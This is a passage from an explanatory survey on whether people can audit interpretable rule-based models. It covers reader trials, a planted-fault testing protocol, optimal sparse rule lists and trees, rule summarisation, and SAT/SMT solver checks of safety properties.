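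- Length: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the answer part of each line.
- Intermediate concepts: 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. Some sets gave each combination a name and a separate definition, and others wrote it out wherever it was needed.
- Repetition: the conditions that applied to the alien in question appeared between 2 and 5 times in the set.

Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. New intermediate concepts hurt performance the most, followed by greater length and then repetition. This ranking was the same across the tasks and for both food and medicine.

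Invented predicates are also intermediate concepts, so this result seems to conflict with the usual reason for inventing them, which is to make programs shorter and clearer. A new concept probably helps when it saves a lot of text and the reader already knows it. The predicate p1 replaced five rules and stood for "parent", a familiar idea. The aliens' concepts were arbitrary combinations that participants had to learn on the spot.

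The ranking also depends on the amounts compared. Going from one concept to five isn't directly comparable to going from two lines to ten, and a thousand extra lines would surely hurt more than one extra concept.

Other trials have compared formats. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, and most also preferred tables. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced their version of decision sets and compared it with decision lists. People answered questions about the sets faster and more accurately, and their written descriptions of which cases belonged to a class were three times as accurate. This fits the earlier finding that each line of a list depends on the lines before it. However, the researchers were testing a format they had designed themselves.

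### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Understanding a program while looking at it is easier than learning a skill from it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether a learned program could teach people to win a game. They measured the effect of an explanation as a difference between two groups:

$$E = C_{\text{examples and explanation}} - C_{\text{examples only}}$$

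A negative value means that the explanation did harm.

The game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns occupying nine territories and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because many people already play the ordinary game well, and three earlier trials with it had shown no consistent effect.

An ILP system called MIPlain learned when the first player can force a win in one, two or three moves. In this program, a "pair" means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and x is the first player. These are the rules for winning in two moves:

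```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B) :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

In English, the strategy is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one, so you complete the other on your next turn. The three-move strategy builds on this one and takes seven rules (clauses) when written out in full.

The main analysis covered 58 of 90 crowd workers, leaving out those whose initial scores were unusually high or low. Everyone studied practice positions with the correct answers, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had adapted from the program. Explanations made no clear difference on positions that people could win in one move. On positions that took two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). On positions that took three moves, the two groups started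 level, but the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). The explanations were correct, so this group probably got worse because people remembered only part of the strategy.

### The bound on useful program size

Ai and colleagues propose that a program can teach people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which has two conditions. One limits the size of the program. Suppose that the learner builds each clause from one of $m$ templates, with one predicate in the conclusion and at most $j$ in the conditions, and that there are $p$ predicates to choose from. There are then at most $m \times p^{1+j}$ possible clauses. If $n$ is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group $H$ can take in, the bound for that group is

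$$B(P,H) = \left(m \, p^{1+j}\right)^n = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

This is the number of programs of that size that the person would, in effect, have to search. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a program from a larger space does harm.

For the island game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so there are $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ possible clauses. They estimate $n$ at about two for the crowd workers and four for a group of university students:

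| Clauses | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | About 34 billion |

The formula is less precise than it looks, because $m$, $p$ and $j$ are the same on both sides of the comparison and the result depends only on whether the program has more than two or four clauses. The estimates of $n$ came from how much of the three-move strategy people could describe afterwards, and the same strategy then served as the example of a program beyond the bound. So the trial didn't test the bound independently. The figure for students comes from only 13 people, and the harm wasn't statistically significant among them.

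The bound also applies to people who have to learn a program and remember it. The Imperial students handled up to eight rules almost perfectly, but they only had to answer questions about a family tree. "Two to four clauses" is not necessarily the largest program that an auditor can check on paper.

The other condition of the window is that using the program must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by adding up the symbols a person has to keep track of at each step. For instance, a board counts as 10 symbols, and working out a single move comes to 34. By this measure, the rule for winning in one move saves no effort, which would explain why it didn't help. The two-move rule saves effort because it replaces looking ahead through the opponent's replies with counting pairs.

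A later trial weakly supports this condition. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught crowd workers to merge two ordered rows of fruit into one and to sort a jumbled row. The weights were hidden, so people had to compare fruits two at a time on a balance. Some participants also saw explanations of merging from a three-clause learned program. The analysis covered 79 of 124 recruits, in four groups of about 20.

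The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because their measure showed no saving of effort. But with groups of 20, the lack of a significant effect is not strong evidence that there was none.

People who learned merging before sorting did significantly better on the final sorting test than people who learned sorting first. This suggests that an auditor should read a program's simple definitions before the ones that use them. But the people who learned merging first had also practised sorting more recently, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of teaching order from that of recency. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that recency may have affected the scores.

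Explanations also seemed to influence how people sorted, without changing their average score. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled quicksort, an efficient sorting method, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the final test. Without explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled merge sort rose from 2 to 9.

### Explanations that language models write

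In the island trial, researchers had to adapt the program into plain English by hand. Language models could do this for much larger programs. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn anything from the explanations that language models write.

An ILP system learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to splitting the possible locations in half. With 16 equally likely locations, a test that splits them eight and eight always leaves eight, while one that splits them one and fifteen usually leaves fifteen. Two language models interpreted the learned program, and a third turned their interpretations into an explanation.

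The analysis covered 144 online participants. Forty learned from practice alone, 62 also had the language models' explanations, and 42 had short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and ordered lists of numbers. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

Expert explanations did seem to help participants who had done well on their first question. Among these 56 people, those given expert explanations chose better circuit tests than either of the other groups. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. The researchers looked at this subgroup only after the planned analysis had found nothing, and it contained fewer than 20 people per condition on average, so the finding needs to be tested in another trial.

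An auditor can learn more from how the researchers chose the explanations. Three language models scored the candidates, and they scored the new explanations higher than the handwritten kind from the island and sorting trials. Yet people learned no more from the new explanations than from practice alone. Some high-scoring candidates for one part of the strategy were also wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

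The models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well out of date, and current ones may write better explanations. Ai and colleagues think the explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task, and a newer model could presumably write shorter ones. But a high score from another language model would not show that people understand the explanations.

### Liking, predicting, explaining and finding faults

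People who like a model may be unable to predict its outputs, and even those who can predict them may not notice when the model is wrong. A trial that measures only preference, prediction or error detection may therefore provide little evidence about the other two.

Whether people like a model is the easiest thing to measure and the least useful. In a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, people who ranked models by how understandable they seemed put trees above rules, and ranked more complex models lower in only one of two cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues found a weak preference for longer rules. A learning algorithm that followed these preferences might produce rules that look convincing but are no easier to check. Trust has a similar problem. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system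 too much.

*Predicting* is what most of the trials measured, or else the closely related skill of using a strategy oneself.

In the island trial, Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe the strategies behind their moves, which proved much harder than choosing the moves. Even among crowd workers who had seen explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of the two-move strategy were good, although about half of the moves were correct. None of the 86 descriptions of the three-move strategy was good, whatever training people had received. These figures somewhat understate what people knew, because the researchers asked about wrong and hesitant moves first. Still, many people chose a correct move that they could not explain.

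None of the trials in the table below measured how well people find faults in a model, which is the skill that matters most in an audit. The learned programs were all correct, so they had no faults to find, and where the rules described imaginary aliens, nobody could judge whether they were true.

| Trial | People analysed | Largest model | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations, Schmid and colleagues | 78 students | 8 rules | Predicting, naming the relation |
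| Imaginary chemistry | 43 students | 4 rules | Predicting |
| Aliens, Lage and colleagues | Crowd workers | 10 lines | Predicting, checking an answer, rating the difficulty |
| Island game, Ai and colleagues | 58 crowd workers, 9 students | 7 clauses | Choosing moves, explaining them |
| Merging and sorting, Ai and colleagues | 79 crowd workers | 3 clauses | Doing the task |
| Circuits, Ai and colleagues | 144 online participants | 5 learned predicates | Doing the task |

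Lage and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. By inspecting it closely, its developers found that the association arose because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment. Reading a model can therefore reveal a dangerous error, but this case doesn't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many errors readers have missed in other models.

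A study of apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is less encouraging. People predicted a model's output better when the model was short and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked also made them less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, perhaps because there was too much information to take in. The models were linear formulas, so the result may not carry over to rules, but it does show that people who can predict a model well may still miss its faults.

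### From ten lines to hundreds

The largest model in the table has 10 lines. The tree for foetal heart recordings described earlier has 109 rules, the tree for home loans has 384, and the world models for Atari games run to more than 4,000 lines.

The trials don't show that people would fail with models of these sizes. Participants spent minutes on each task and mostly had no expertise, whereas an auditor may have weeks, relevant training and software for searching the rules. Nor do they show that people would succeed. Suppose that a reader judges each rule correctly 95% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of judging every rule correctly is then

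$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \qquad\qquad 0.95^{109} \approx 0.4\%$$

Real mistakes won't be independent, but the direction of the effect is clear. Ten lines also fit on one page, so the trials provide almost no evidence about whether people can find the relevant rules in a long document.

According to Ai and colleagues, experts had difficulty understanding decision trees that ID3, an early learner, had produced for chess endgames, because the trees were too complex. This observation involved real experts reading learned models, but it was not a controlled trial and doesn't show at what size the trees became difficult to understand.

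### A protocol for testing one's own model

Published trials can't settle whether people can audit a particular model, so its owner should run a trial on that model. For example, a hospital with a learned set of 300 rules for flagging high-risk patients could test whether its doctors can find errors in them.

The hospital should first make several copies of the model and plant faults in them. The faults should resemble the ones it fears:

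- A wrong threshold, such as "age over 80" where the original had "age over 50".
- A false but plausible rule, such as one that treats asthma as a sign of low risk.
- A missing exception, which a reader can notice only by comparing rules.
- A misleading name, such as a predicate called "smoker" that is true of anyone who has ever smoked. Readers need sample cases to detect this one.

Someone who won't be a reader should plant the faults and confirm that each one changes the answer for some realistic patients, because a reader would be right to ignore a fault that doesn't. A few copies should contain no planted faults, to show how often readers object to rules that are fine. Each doctor should see only one copy, because a second reading would be easier, and shouldn't know how many faults to expect.

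The test readers should be the people who would do the real audit. The difference between the Imperial and Osnabrück students shows that results from one group can be a misleading guide to another. Test readers should also receive the training they would get for the real audit, including how the model resolves conflicts between rules.

Readers should also have the same time per rule. If the hospital can give each auditor ten hours for 300 rules, that is two minutes per rule. Recording when each reader finds each fault helps too. If readers are still finding new faults in the last hour, the audit needs more time. If they stop finding any after four hours, longer reading probably won't help.

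A control group should look for the same faults without seeing the rules. These doctors get the same task description, sample patients with the model's answers, and amount of time, and they can try the model on patients they make up. Many faults are obvious from a model's answers, so without this group the hospital can't tell how much reading the rules helped. The hospital should assign doctors to the groups at random and count a fault as found only if the doctor describes which patients get the wrong answer and why.

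The benefit of reading is then

$$\text{share of faults found with the rules} - \text{share found without them}$$

Suppose six doctors in each group look for ten faults each. If the doctors with the rules find 42 of 60 and the others find 27 of 60, the benefit is 70% − 45% = 25 percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 points. The true uncertainty is larger because one careful doctor can account for many of the faults found.

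Planted faults also help to estimate how many real ones remain:

$$\text{real faults in total} \approx \frac{\text{real faults found}}{\text{share of planted faults found}}$$

If a doctor finds seven of the ten planted faults and also seven real ones, there are probably about ten real ones, so about three are still hidden. This estimate works only if the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. They may well be harder to find, since the planted faults are ones that somebody was able to think of.

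A reader who finds all 30 faults in a test may still miss others. Someone who misses 10% of faults has a 4% chance of finding all 30, so a perfect score lets the hospital be about 95% confident only that the reader misses fewer than 10%. That may be enough for a model that suggests which patients to call first, but not for a claim that a dangerous behaviour never occurs.

Finally, the hospital should repeat the test with self-contained parts of the model, say 10 rules and then 50, allowing the same time per rule. If doctors find 90% of the faults among 10 rules but only 40% among 300, the size of the model is probably the problem. If they find 40% at every size, a smaller model probably won't help, and the hospital should look at the names, the doctors' training or the time allowed.

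## Making the model smaller or better organised

If readers fail a test like the one just described, the model's owner can learn a smaller model, rewrite the existing one without changing its answers, or keep it and give readers a summary. It makes sense to try these in order, because a smaller model usually has less behaviour to check, while rewriting only describes the same behaviour in fewer words and a summary omits part of it.

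### Learning a small model from the start

CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's Florida list, minimises training error plus a penalty on size. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, set the penalty at $\lambda$ for each rule and add the two to get a list's score. Suppose that a list with three rules gets 330 of 1,000 training cases wrong, and that a fourth rule would reduce this to 322:

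| Price per rule | Score with three rules | Score with four rules |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.330 + 0.030 = 0.360 | 0.322 + 0.040 = 0.362 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 0.330 + 0.015 = 0.345 | 0.322 + 0.020 = 0.342 |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule has to prevent more than ten mistakes to improve the score. The fourth rule prevents eight, so the three-rule list is better. At $\lambda = 0.005$, a rule breaks even at five mistakes, so the fourth rule stays.

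For the Florida data, Angelino and colleagues had about 122 conditions to build rules from, such as "age 18-20 and male". These can form about 213 million ordered lists of up to four conditions. CORELS builds lists from the top, which lets it skip most of these. In the example above, suppose a list's first two rules already get 345 cases wrong. At $\lambda = 0.01$, every list that begins with those two rules scores at least 0.345 + 0.020 = 0.365, because later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The three-rule list scores 0.360, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules at once. When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal.

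With $\lambda = 0.005$, the optimal lists for 6,907 people in the Florida data had three or four rules. Angelino and colleagues learned a list from each of ten overlapping portions of the data and got nearly the same rules every time. None of the lists used race, even when it was available. Angelino and colleagues report that the lists were as accurate as random forests. Lower values of $\lambda$ gave longer lists that varied more from one portion to the next. The lists are proven optimal only on the training data, and only among lists built from the chosen conditions, which combined at most two features each.

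A small model can be easy to read partly because it leaves out rare cases, which matters for safety. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per rule, each rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases, since otherwise it can't prevent enough mistakes to offset the penalty. If a hospital has 20,000 past patients and $\lambda = 0.01$, no rule that applies to fewer than 200 of them can appear in the list, even if it would correct 150 fatal misjudgements. Those patients fall under a broader rule or the default, and a reader can't tell from the list that they exist.

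One remedy is to count some mistakes more heavily than others. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), which does for trees roughly what CORELS does for lists, can handle objectives that treat false alarms and missed cases differently, according to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020). If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal the tree might be. It handles tens of thousands of cases well but works best with a small or medium number of features.

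A penalty on size also prevents some redundancy. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes GOSDT's predecessor, notes that its trees never contain a question whose two answers lead straight to the same prediction. But more complicated redundancy can remain, as it did in the optimised trees that Siala and colleagues tested.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that lists can express more than trees of the same size, so a list may be more compact than a tree. But the order of its rules makes a list harder to explain, unless all the rules give the same answer, as in Rudin's Florida list. Angelino and colleagues mention that CORELS could enforce this restriction, although they suggest it for other reasons. The best list that meets it may be longer or less accurate than the best unrestricted one.

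### When an accurate small model exists

An algorithm can find a small, accurate model only if there is one to find. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that there often is. They consider the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

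Here $f^*$ is the best model in the family $\mathcal{F}$, and $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the user will tolerate. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model. Suppose the best model is a tree with 200 leaves, and some tree with ten leaves gives a different answer in only 2% of cases. The small tree's error is at most two percentage points higher, so with $\epsilon = 0.02$ it belongs to the set. The argument therefore depends on whether simple models can closely approximate complex ones, and the proofs hold only under assumptions about this.

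*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set of near-best models tends to be large when outcomes are partly random. Complex models fit the noise in the training data and then do worse on new cases, so the analyst switches to a simpler family, in which a larger fraction of the models perform about as well as the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that if many models in the simpler family are good, an even simpler family probably contains good ones too.

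In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restricts the claim to noisy problems. Of two manholes with identical records, one may catch fire and the other not, so no model can predict manhole fires perfectly. She counts vision and language as non-noisy (a photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair) and says that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate both. She considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input and contain no rules, so evidence for simple models isn't always evidence for rule sets.

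Noise can't be the whole explanation. The next word of a text is far from certain given the words before it, yet large networks predict it much better than small models do. Presumably no small model can imitate them closely enough.

The case for simple models is also weak for the world models that safety proposals need. The water tank's world model was short because the physics was simple, not because of noise. The noise argument gives no reason to expect a short model of a complicated but fairly predictable system, such as a large piece of software. Human behaviour is noisy, so a short model may predict it as well as a long one, but both may be wrong much of the time. A safety proof needs a model that covers everything people might do, and a short model doesn't provide that just by predicting as well as a long one.

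The Rashomon set also makes it harder to know whether a model's rules are true. The statistician Leo Breiman, whose 2001 paper Rudin is discussing, imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests but give different pictures of how nature works. If many models fit equally well, being short and accurate is weak evidence that a model describes the real mechanism. An expert can at least compare the models, and where they disagree, the expert knows that the data alone can't settle the matter. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the near-optimal lists, and Rudin says that researchers can do the same for sparse trees.

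*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, as an easy way to guess whether a small model will be accurate enough. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. If a neural network is far ahead of everything else, a small model will probably be less accurate.

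Not everyone agrees that accuracy and interpretability rarely conflict. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, say that users often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They give this as the motivation for their project and don't measure it. Their project also covers images, text and time series, so they may have different problems in mind than Rudin does.

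### What small trees cost in accuracy

In the most extensive recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, 79 of which were binary classification problems. They limited both GOSDT and an ordinary greedy tree learner to a depth of six because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

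The two kinds of tree classified about equally well, though the greedy ones did slightly better. GOSDT's trees had markedly fewer nodes but took about a hundred times as long to learn, even with the faster version of GOSDT from *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), which uses a larger model to guide the search. For most audits, the smaller trees probably save readers enough time to justify the extra computing time.

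GOSDT was also distinctly sensitive to class imbalance. Billa and colleagues don't explain why, but this fits the earlier point that penalising size works against rare cases.

Trees did worse at predicting numbers. They were in the lowest of three groups, well behind additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Symbolic regression's advantage shrank as the datasets grew. Billa and colleagues tripled its running time on ten of the larger datasets, but the accuracy barely changed. The formulas stayed short however much data there was, so they concluded that the penalty on complexity was probably too strict. A model's owner who gets more data should therefore reconsider the penalty, even if it worked well before.

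The benchmark included no black-box models, such as random forests or ordinary neural networks, so it can't show how much performance small trees lose compared with them. Angelino and colleagues' comparison with random forests does measure the difference, but only on a few datasets about crime and policing. The losses described earlier for knowledge graphs and simulated robots suggest that the difference is larger elsewhere.

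### Removing redundant rules and literals

If no smaller model is accurate enough, the owner can at least delete text that makes no difference. Take these rules from a decision tree, where everyone else is low-risk:

```
IF smoker AND over 60            THEN high risk
IF smoker AND NOT over 60        THEN high risk
IF NOT smoker AND over 60        THEN high risk
```

A program can simplify them one step at a time:

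1. Drop "over 60" from the first rule. This extends it to younger smokers, but the second rule already makes them high-risk, so no answer changes.
2. Delete the second rule. The first now covers all smokers.
3. Drop "not smoker" from the third rule. This extends it to smokers over 60, whom the first rule covers.

Two rules with one literal each remain:

```
IF smoker       THEN high risk
IF over 60      THEN high risk
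```

The program has to check for redundant literals again after every step. At the start, either literal in the first rule could have been dropped on its own, but without both, the rule would have classified everybody as high-risk.

This kind of simplification doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model still gives the same answer for every possible input. How much it shrinks the model depends on the learner. Judging by Siala and colleagues' tests, it would shrink a greedy tree considerably but barely shrink a rule set from Orange or Boomer.

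The check must cover all possible inputs, not just the training data. Suppose a bank lends to "homeowners who are not bankrupt", and no homeowner in its records has ever been bankrupt. The words "not bankrupt" make no difference on those records, but if a program deletes them, the bank will lend to any bankrupt homeowner who applies later.

Some models stay large even with all redundancy removed. For example, a rule set that determines whether an odd number of ten switches are on, with "no" as the default, needs a separate rule for each of the 512 combinations with an odd number on. Each rule must test all ten switches, so the rule set contains 5,120 literals, none of them redundant.

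### Naming shared conditions

The switches become manageable if the model can define intermediate concepts:

```
odd2 :- switch1, not switch2.
odd2 :- not switch1, switch2.
odd3 :- odd2, not switch3.
odd3 :- not odd2, switch3.
```

Here odd2 means that an odd number of the first two switches are on, and odd3 means the same for the first three. Defining odd2 through odd10 takes 18 rules and 36 literals in total. The behaviour is the same, but the definitions are now nested nine deep.

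Savings are usually smaller than this and come from plain repetition. If forty rules all contain the same four conditions, those conditions take up 160 literals. If the owner gives the combination a name, the forty rules need one literal each and the definition needs four, for a total of 44. In general, naming $k$ conditions that appear together in $m$ rules saves

$$mk - (m + k) \text{ literals}$$

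For two conditions that appear together twice, the saving is zero.

Each new name is also a concept the reader must learn, and in the trial by Lage and colleagues new concepts hurt performance more than extra length did. An owner can allow for this by penalising each new name, much as CORELS penalises each rule. If the penalty for a name equals the penalty for twenty literals, naming a pair of conditions is worthwhile only if the pair appears in at least 23 rules.

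Programmers call this sort of reorganisation *refactoring*. Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2021) automated it for logic programs in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*. Their system, Knorf, invents predicates to make a program shorter and less repetitive, and uses a constraint solver to choose among the possible rewrites. It was designed to help learning programs, not human readers. An ILP system that started from refactored knowledge could be up to four times as accurate and learn in half the time, but this doesn't show that people find the refactored programs easier to check.

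Predicates invented in this way lack meaningful names. LILO (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a system that tries to supply them. It collects fragments that recur across many small programs into a library of reusable functions, and has a language model write a name and description for each. The main evaluation measured how many programming tasks LILO could solve, so it provides little evidence about whether an auditor could rely on the names.

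A good name lets an expert judge the shared conditions once instead of forty times, and correct a mistake in one place. But a misleading name can cause readers to misread every rule that uses it. For example, if the four conditions are "over 50", "smoker", "high blood pressure" and "no regular exercise", and a language model names the combination "heart_risk", a doctor may assume that it includes people with diabetes. Readers should see the definition next to the name, at least until they know it well.

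### Summaries and pictures of the rules

When a model is still too long, readers can work from a summary. Adilova and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly merges the two most similar rules with the same answer. Take these three rules, with ages and blood pressures in whole numbers:

```
IF age 50-60 AND blood pressure 150-170   THEN high risk
IF age 62-70 AND blood pressure 160-180   THEN high risk
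IF age 55-60 AND blood pressure 171-180   THEN low risk
```

Merging the first two gives

```
IF age 50-70 AND blood pressure 150-180   THEN high risk
```

The third rule lies entirely inside the merged rule but has a different answer, so it is an exception. Two of the three original rules inside the merged rule have the same answer as the merged rule, so its *coherence* is 2/3. The user sets the minimum coherence, and the method would accept this merger with a minimum of 0.6 but not 0.7.

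On the tree for foetal heart recordings, merging at a coherence threshold of 0.6 reduced the rules from 109 to 54 and the literals from 818 to 342, though 33 of the 54 were original rules that the method couldn't merge. The summary is less faithful to the model than readers might infer from the coherence threshold. A merged rule can also cover gaps between the original rules, such as patients aged 61 in the example, so even one with no exceptions can disagree with the model on some cases.

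The cases where a summary disagrees with the full model may be the ones that matter most. One line in a summary of the heart-recording tree classifies a recording as healthy if a measurement called the histogram mode is below 148.5. This matches the tree's classification for 881 recordings, or 97% of those the line applies to. The tree classifies the other 3%, roughly 27 recordings, as "suspect" or "pathological". A doctor who read only that line would get a good general idea of the model but would wrongly think it classified those 27 recordings as healthy.

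Summarising rules that predict numbers makes the predictions less precise. One summary reduced 396 rules for estimating the energy of alloys to 11, but each of the 11 could predict a range up to 0.35 wide, when the actual values ran from 0 to about 0.77.

Adilova and colleagues intend the summary as a starting point and let the user open any merged rule to see the originals. Their home-loan example shows why users need this. A merged rule implied that a refused applicant could get approval by improving one credit score. But the original rules included an exception that refused applicants even with a high score, so the applicant would have had to change something else as well. They tested the method on four models through worked examples like this one and did not run a trial with readers.

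A summary of this kind can still support the safety claim that something never happens, because every case covered by an original rule is also covered by a summary rule with the same answer. Suppose that 40 of a tank controller's 200 rules open the inlet, which otherwise stays closed. If the summary merges those 40 into three rules that all require the level to be under 96 cm, a reader can tell from the three that the controller never opens the inlet at 96 cm or above. If a merged rule instead opened the inlet at 98 cm, the controller might or might not do so, and the reader would have to check the original rules. An auditor therefore needs to know in which direction a summary can be wrong, because one that merely agrees with the model in 97% of cases can't show that something never happens.

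Better layout avoids these problems because it leaves nothing out. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, tested two changes to the usual list of text. One was to align the rules in a table with a column for each feature, as in this version of the two rules from the first section:

| Age | Smoker | Blood pressure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | Yes | | High risk |
| | | Over 150 | High risk |

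The other change replaced the written values with small graphics that show where a range lies. In an experiment with online participants, both changes made people faster without reducing their accuracy. Alignment had a very strong effect, and graphics had a more moderate one. An empty cell also makes it obvious that a rule ignores a feature, which is easy to miss in text.

The experiment used small rule sets, and Adilova and colleagues say displaying large ones effectively is still difficult. Yuan and colleagues note that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting. A table of 300 rules would be quicker to search than 300 lines of text, but someone would still have to judge every row.

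An owner can test a summary or a new layout with the planted faults described in the previous section. Part of the summary test needs no readers. If changing "over 50" to "over 80" in one original rule leaves the summary unchanged, a person who reads only the summary can't find that fault.

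## Using solvers to answer what readers cannot

A program can search a rule model that is too long for a person to read, because the model is still an exact logical object. A *SAT solver* takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. An *SMT solver* does the same for conditions that also involve numbers, such as "age over 50". To check a model, an auditor writes it as a formula, adds a description of a dangerous case, and runs the solver on both together. Any values the solver finds are an example of the dangerous case, while a proof that none exist means the model can never produce it.

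### A safety question, step by step

Suppose the four-input decision list from the first section decides whether a cutting machine keeps running (1) or stops (0). The inputs a, b, c and d now have names:

```
R1:  IF operator AND guard_shut         THEN run
R2:  ELSE IF hand AND alarm             THEN stop
R3:  ELSE IF NOT operator AND hand      THEN stop
     ELSE                                    run
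```

Here "operator" means an operator is at the controls, and "hand" means a sensor has detected a hand near the blade. The safety question is whether the machine can run while the sensor detects a hand and the guard is open.

The formula has one variable for each rule's condition and one for the output:

```
r1   is true exactly when   operator AND guard_shut
r2   is true exactly when   hand AND alarm
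r3   is true exactly when   NOT operator AND hand
run  is true exactly when   r1 OR (NOT r2 AND NOT r3)
```

The last line encodes the order of the rules. The machine runs if R1 fires, or if neither of the stopping rules does. The auditor then adds the dangerous case: "hand" is true, "guard_shut" is false and "run" is true. From there the solver can work out everything else:

1. The guard is open, so r1 is false.
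2. The machine runs although r1 is false, so r2 and r3 must both be false.
3. There is a hand and r2 is false, so the alarm is off.
4. There is a hand and r3 is false, so the operator is present.

These values satisfy every line, so the dangerous case can happen. When an operator is present, the guard is open, a hand is near the blade and there is no alarm, no rule fires and the default keeps the machine running. This happens for only one of the sixteen inputs, and a reader who checked the three rules but not the default would miss it.

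The owner can repair the list by adding a fourth rule just before the default, "else if hand and not guard_shut then stop". The formula gets a variable r4 for the new rule's condition, and "run" now also requires r4 to be false unless r1 is true. When a hand is detected and the guard is open, r1 is false and r4 is true, which contradicts "run". This proves that the repaired list never runs the machine in that case.

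In larger formulas, not every value follows from those already known, so the solver has to guess some. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver backs up and records the reason so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. The number of guesses can grow very quickly, which leads to the worst-case complexity described earlier.

A plain SAT solver treats thresholds such as "age over 60" and "age over 50" as unrelated variables, so it may return a patient who is over 60 but not over 50. An SMT solver avoids this because it handles numerical comparisons directly. The alternative is to add the missing facts as extra conditions, such as that anyone over 60 is also over 50. Siala and colleagues did this automatically for every model they tested, usually in under a second.

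### Explanations and other queries

The same formula can also produce explanations, because a solver can do each check in the earlier search for an abductive explanation, which dropped one input value at a time. The input in that example was no operator, a shut guard, a detected hand and an active alarm. To test whether the alarm matters, the program leaves "alarm" free, keeps "no operator" and "hand" fixed, and requires the machine to run. The solver finds no solution, so the alarm is not part of the explanation. The search takes one solver run per input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that finding an explanation with the fewest possible inputs requires a more elaborate search. The extra work may not be worthwhile. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, experiments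 have not found the shortest explanations to be significantly shorter than those found by dropping inputs one at a time.

An auditor can put many other questions in this form:

- What would change this answer? Free some of the inputs and require a different answer. The solver's values are a way to get it.
- Can two rules with different answers fire together? Require both conditions to hold.
- Does the default ever apply? Require every rule's condition to fail.
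- Do two versions of a model ever disagree? Give both the same inputs and require different outputs. An owner who has simplified a model can use this to confirm that no answer changed.

It is harder to determine whether a feature such as gender contributed to a loan refusal, because this means determining whether gender appears in *any* abductive explanation of the refusal. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report a fast method for decision trees, but for a general collection of rules the problem is at least as hard as a class of problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Marques-Silva mentions a method designed for random forests that is orders of magnitude faster than using a general-purpose solver.

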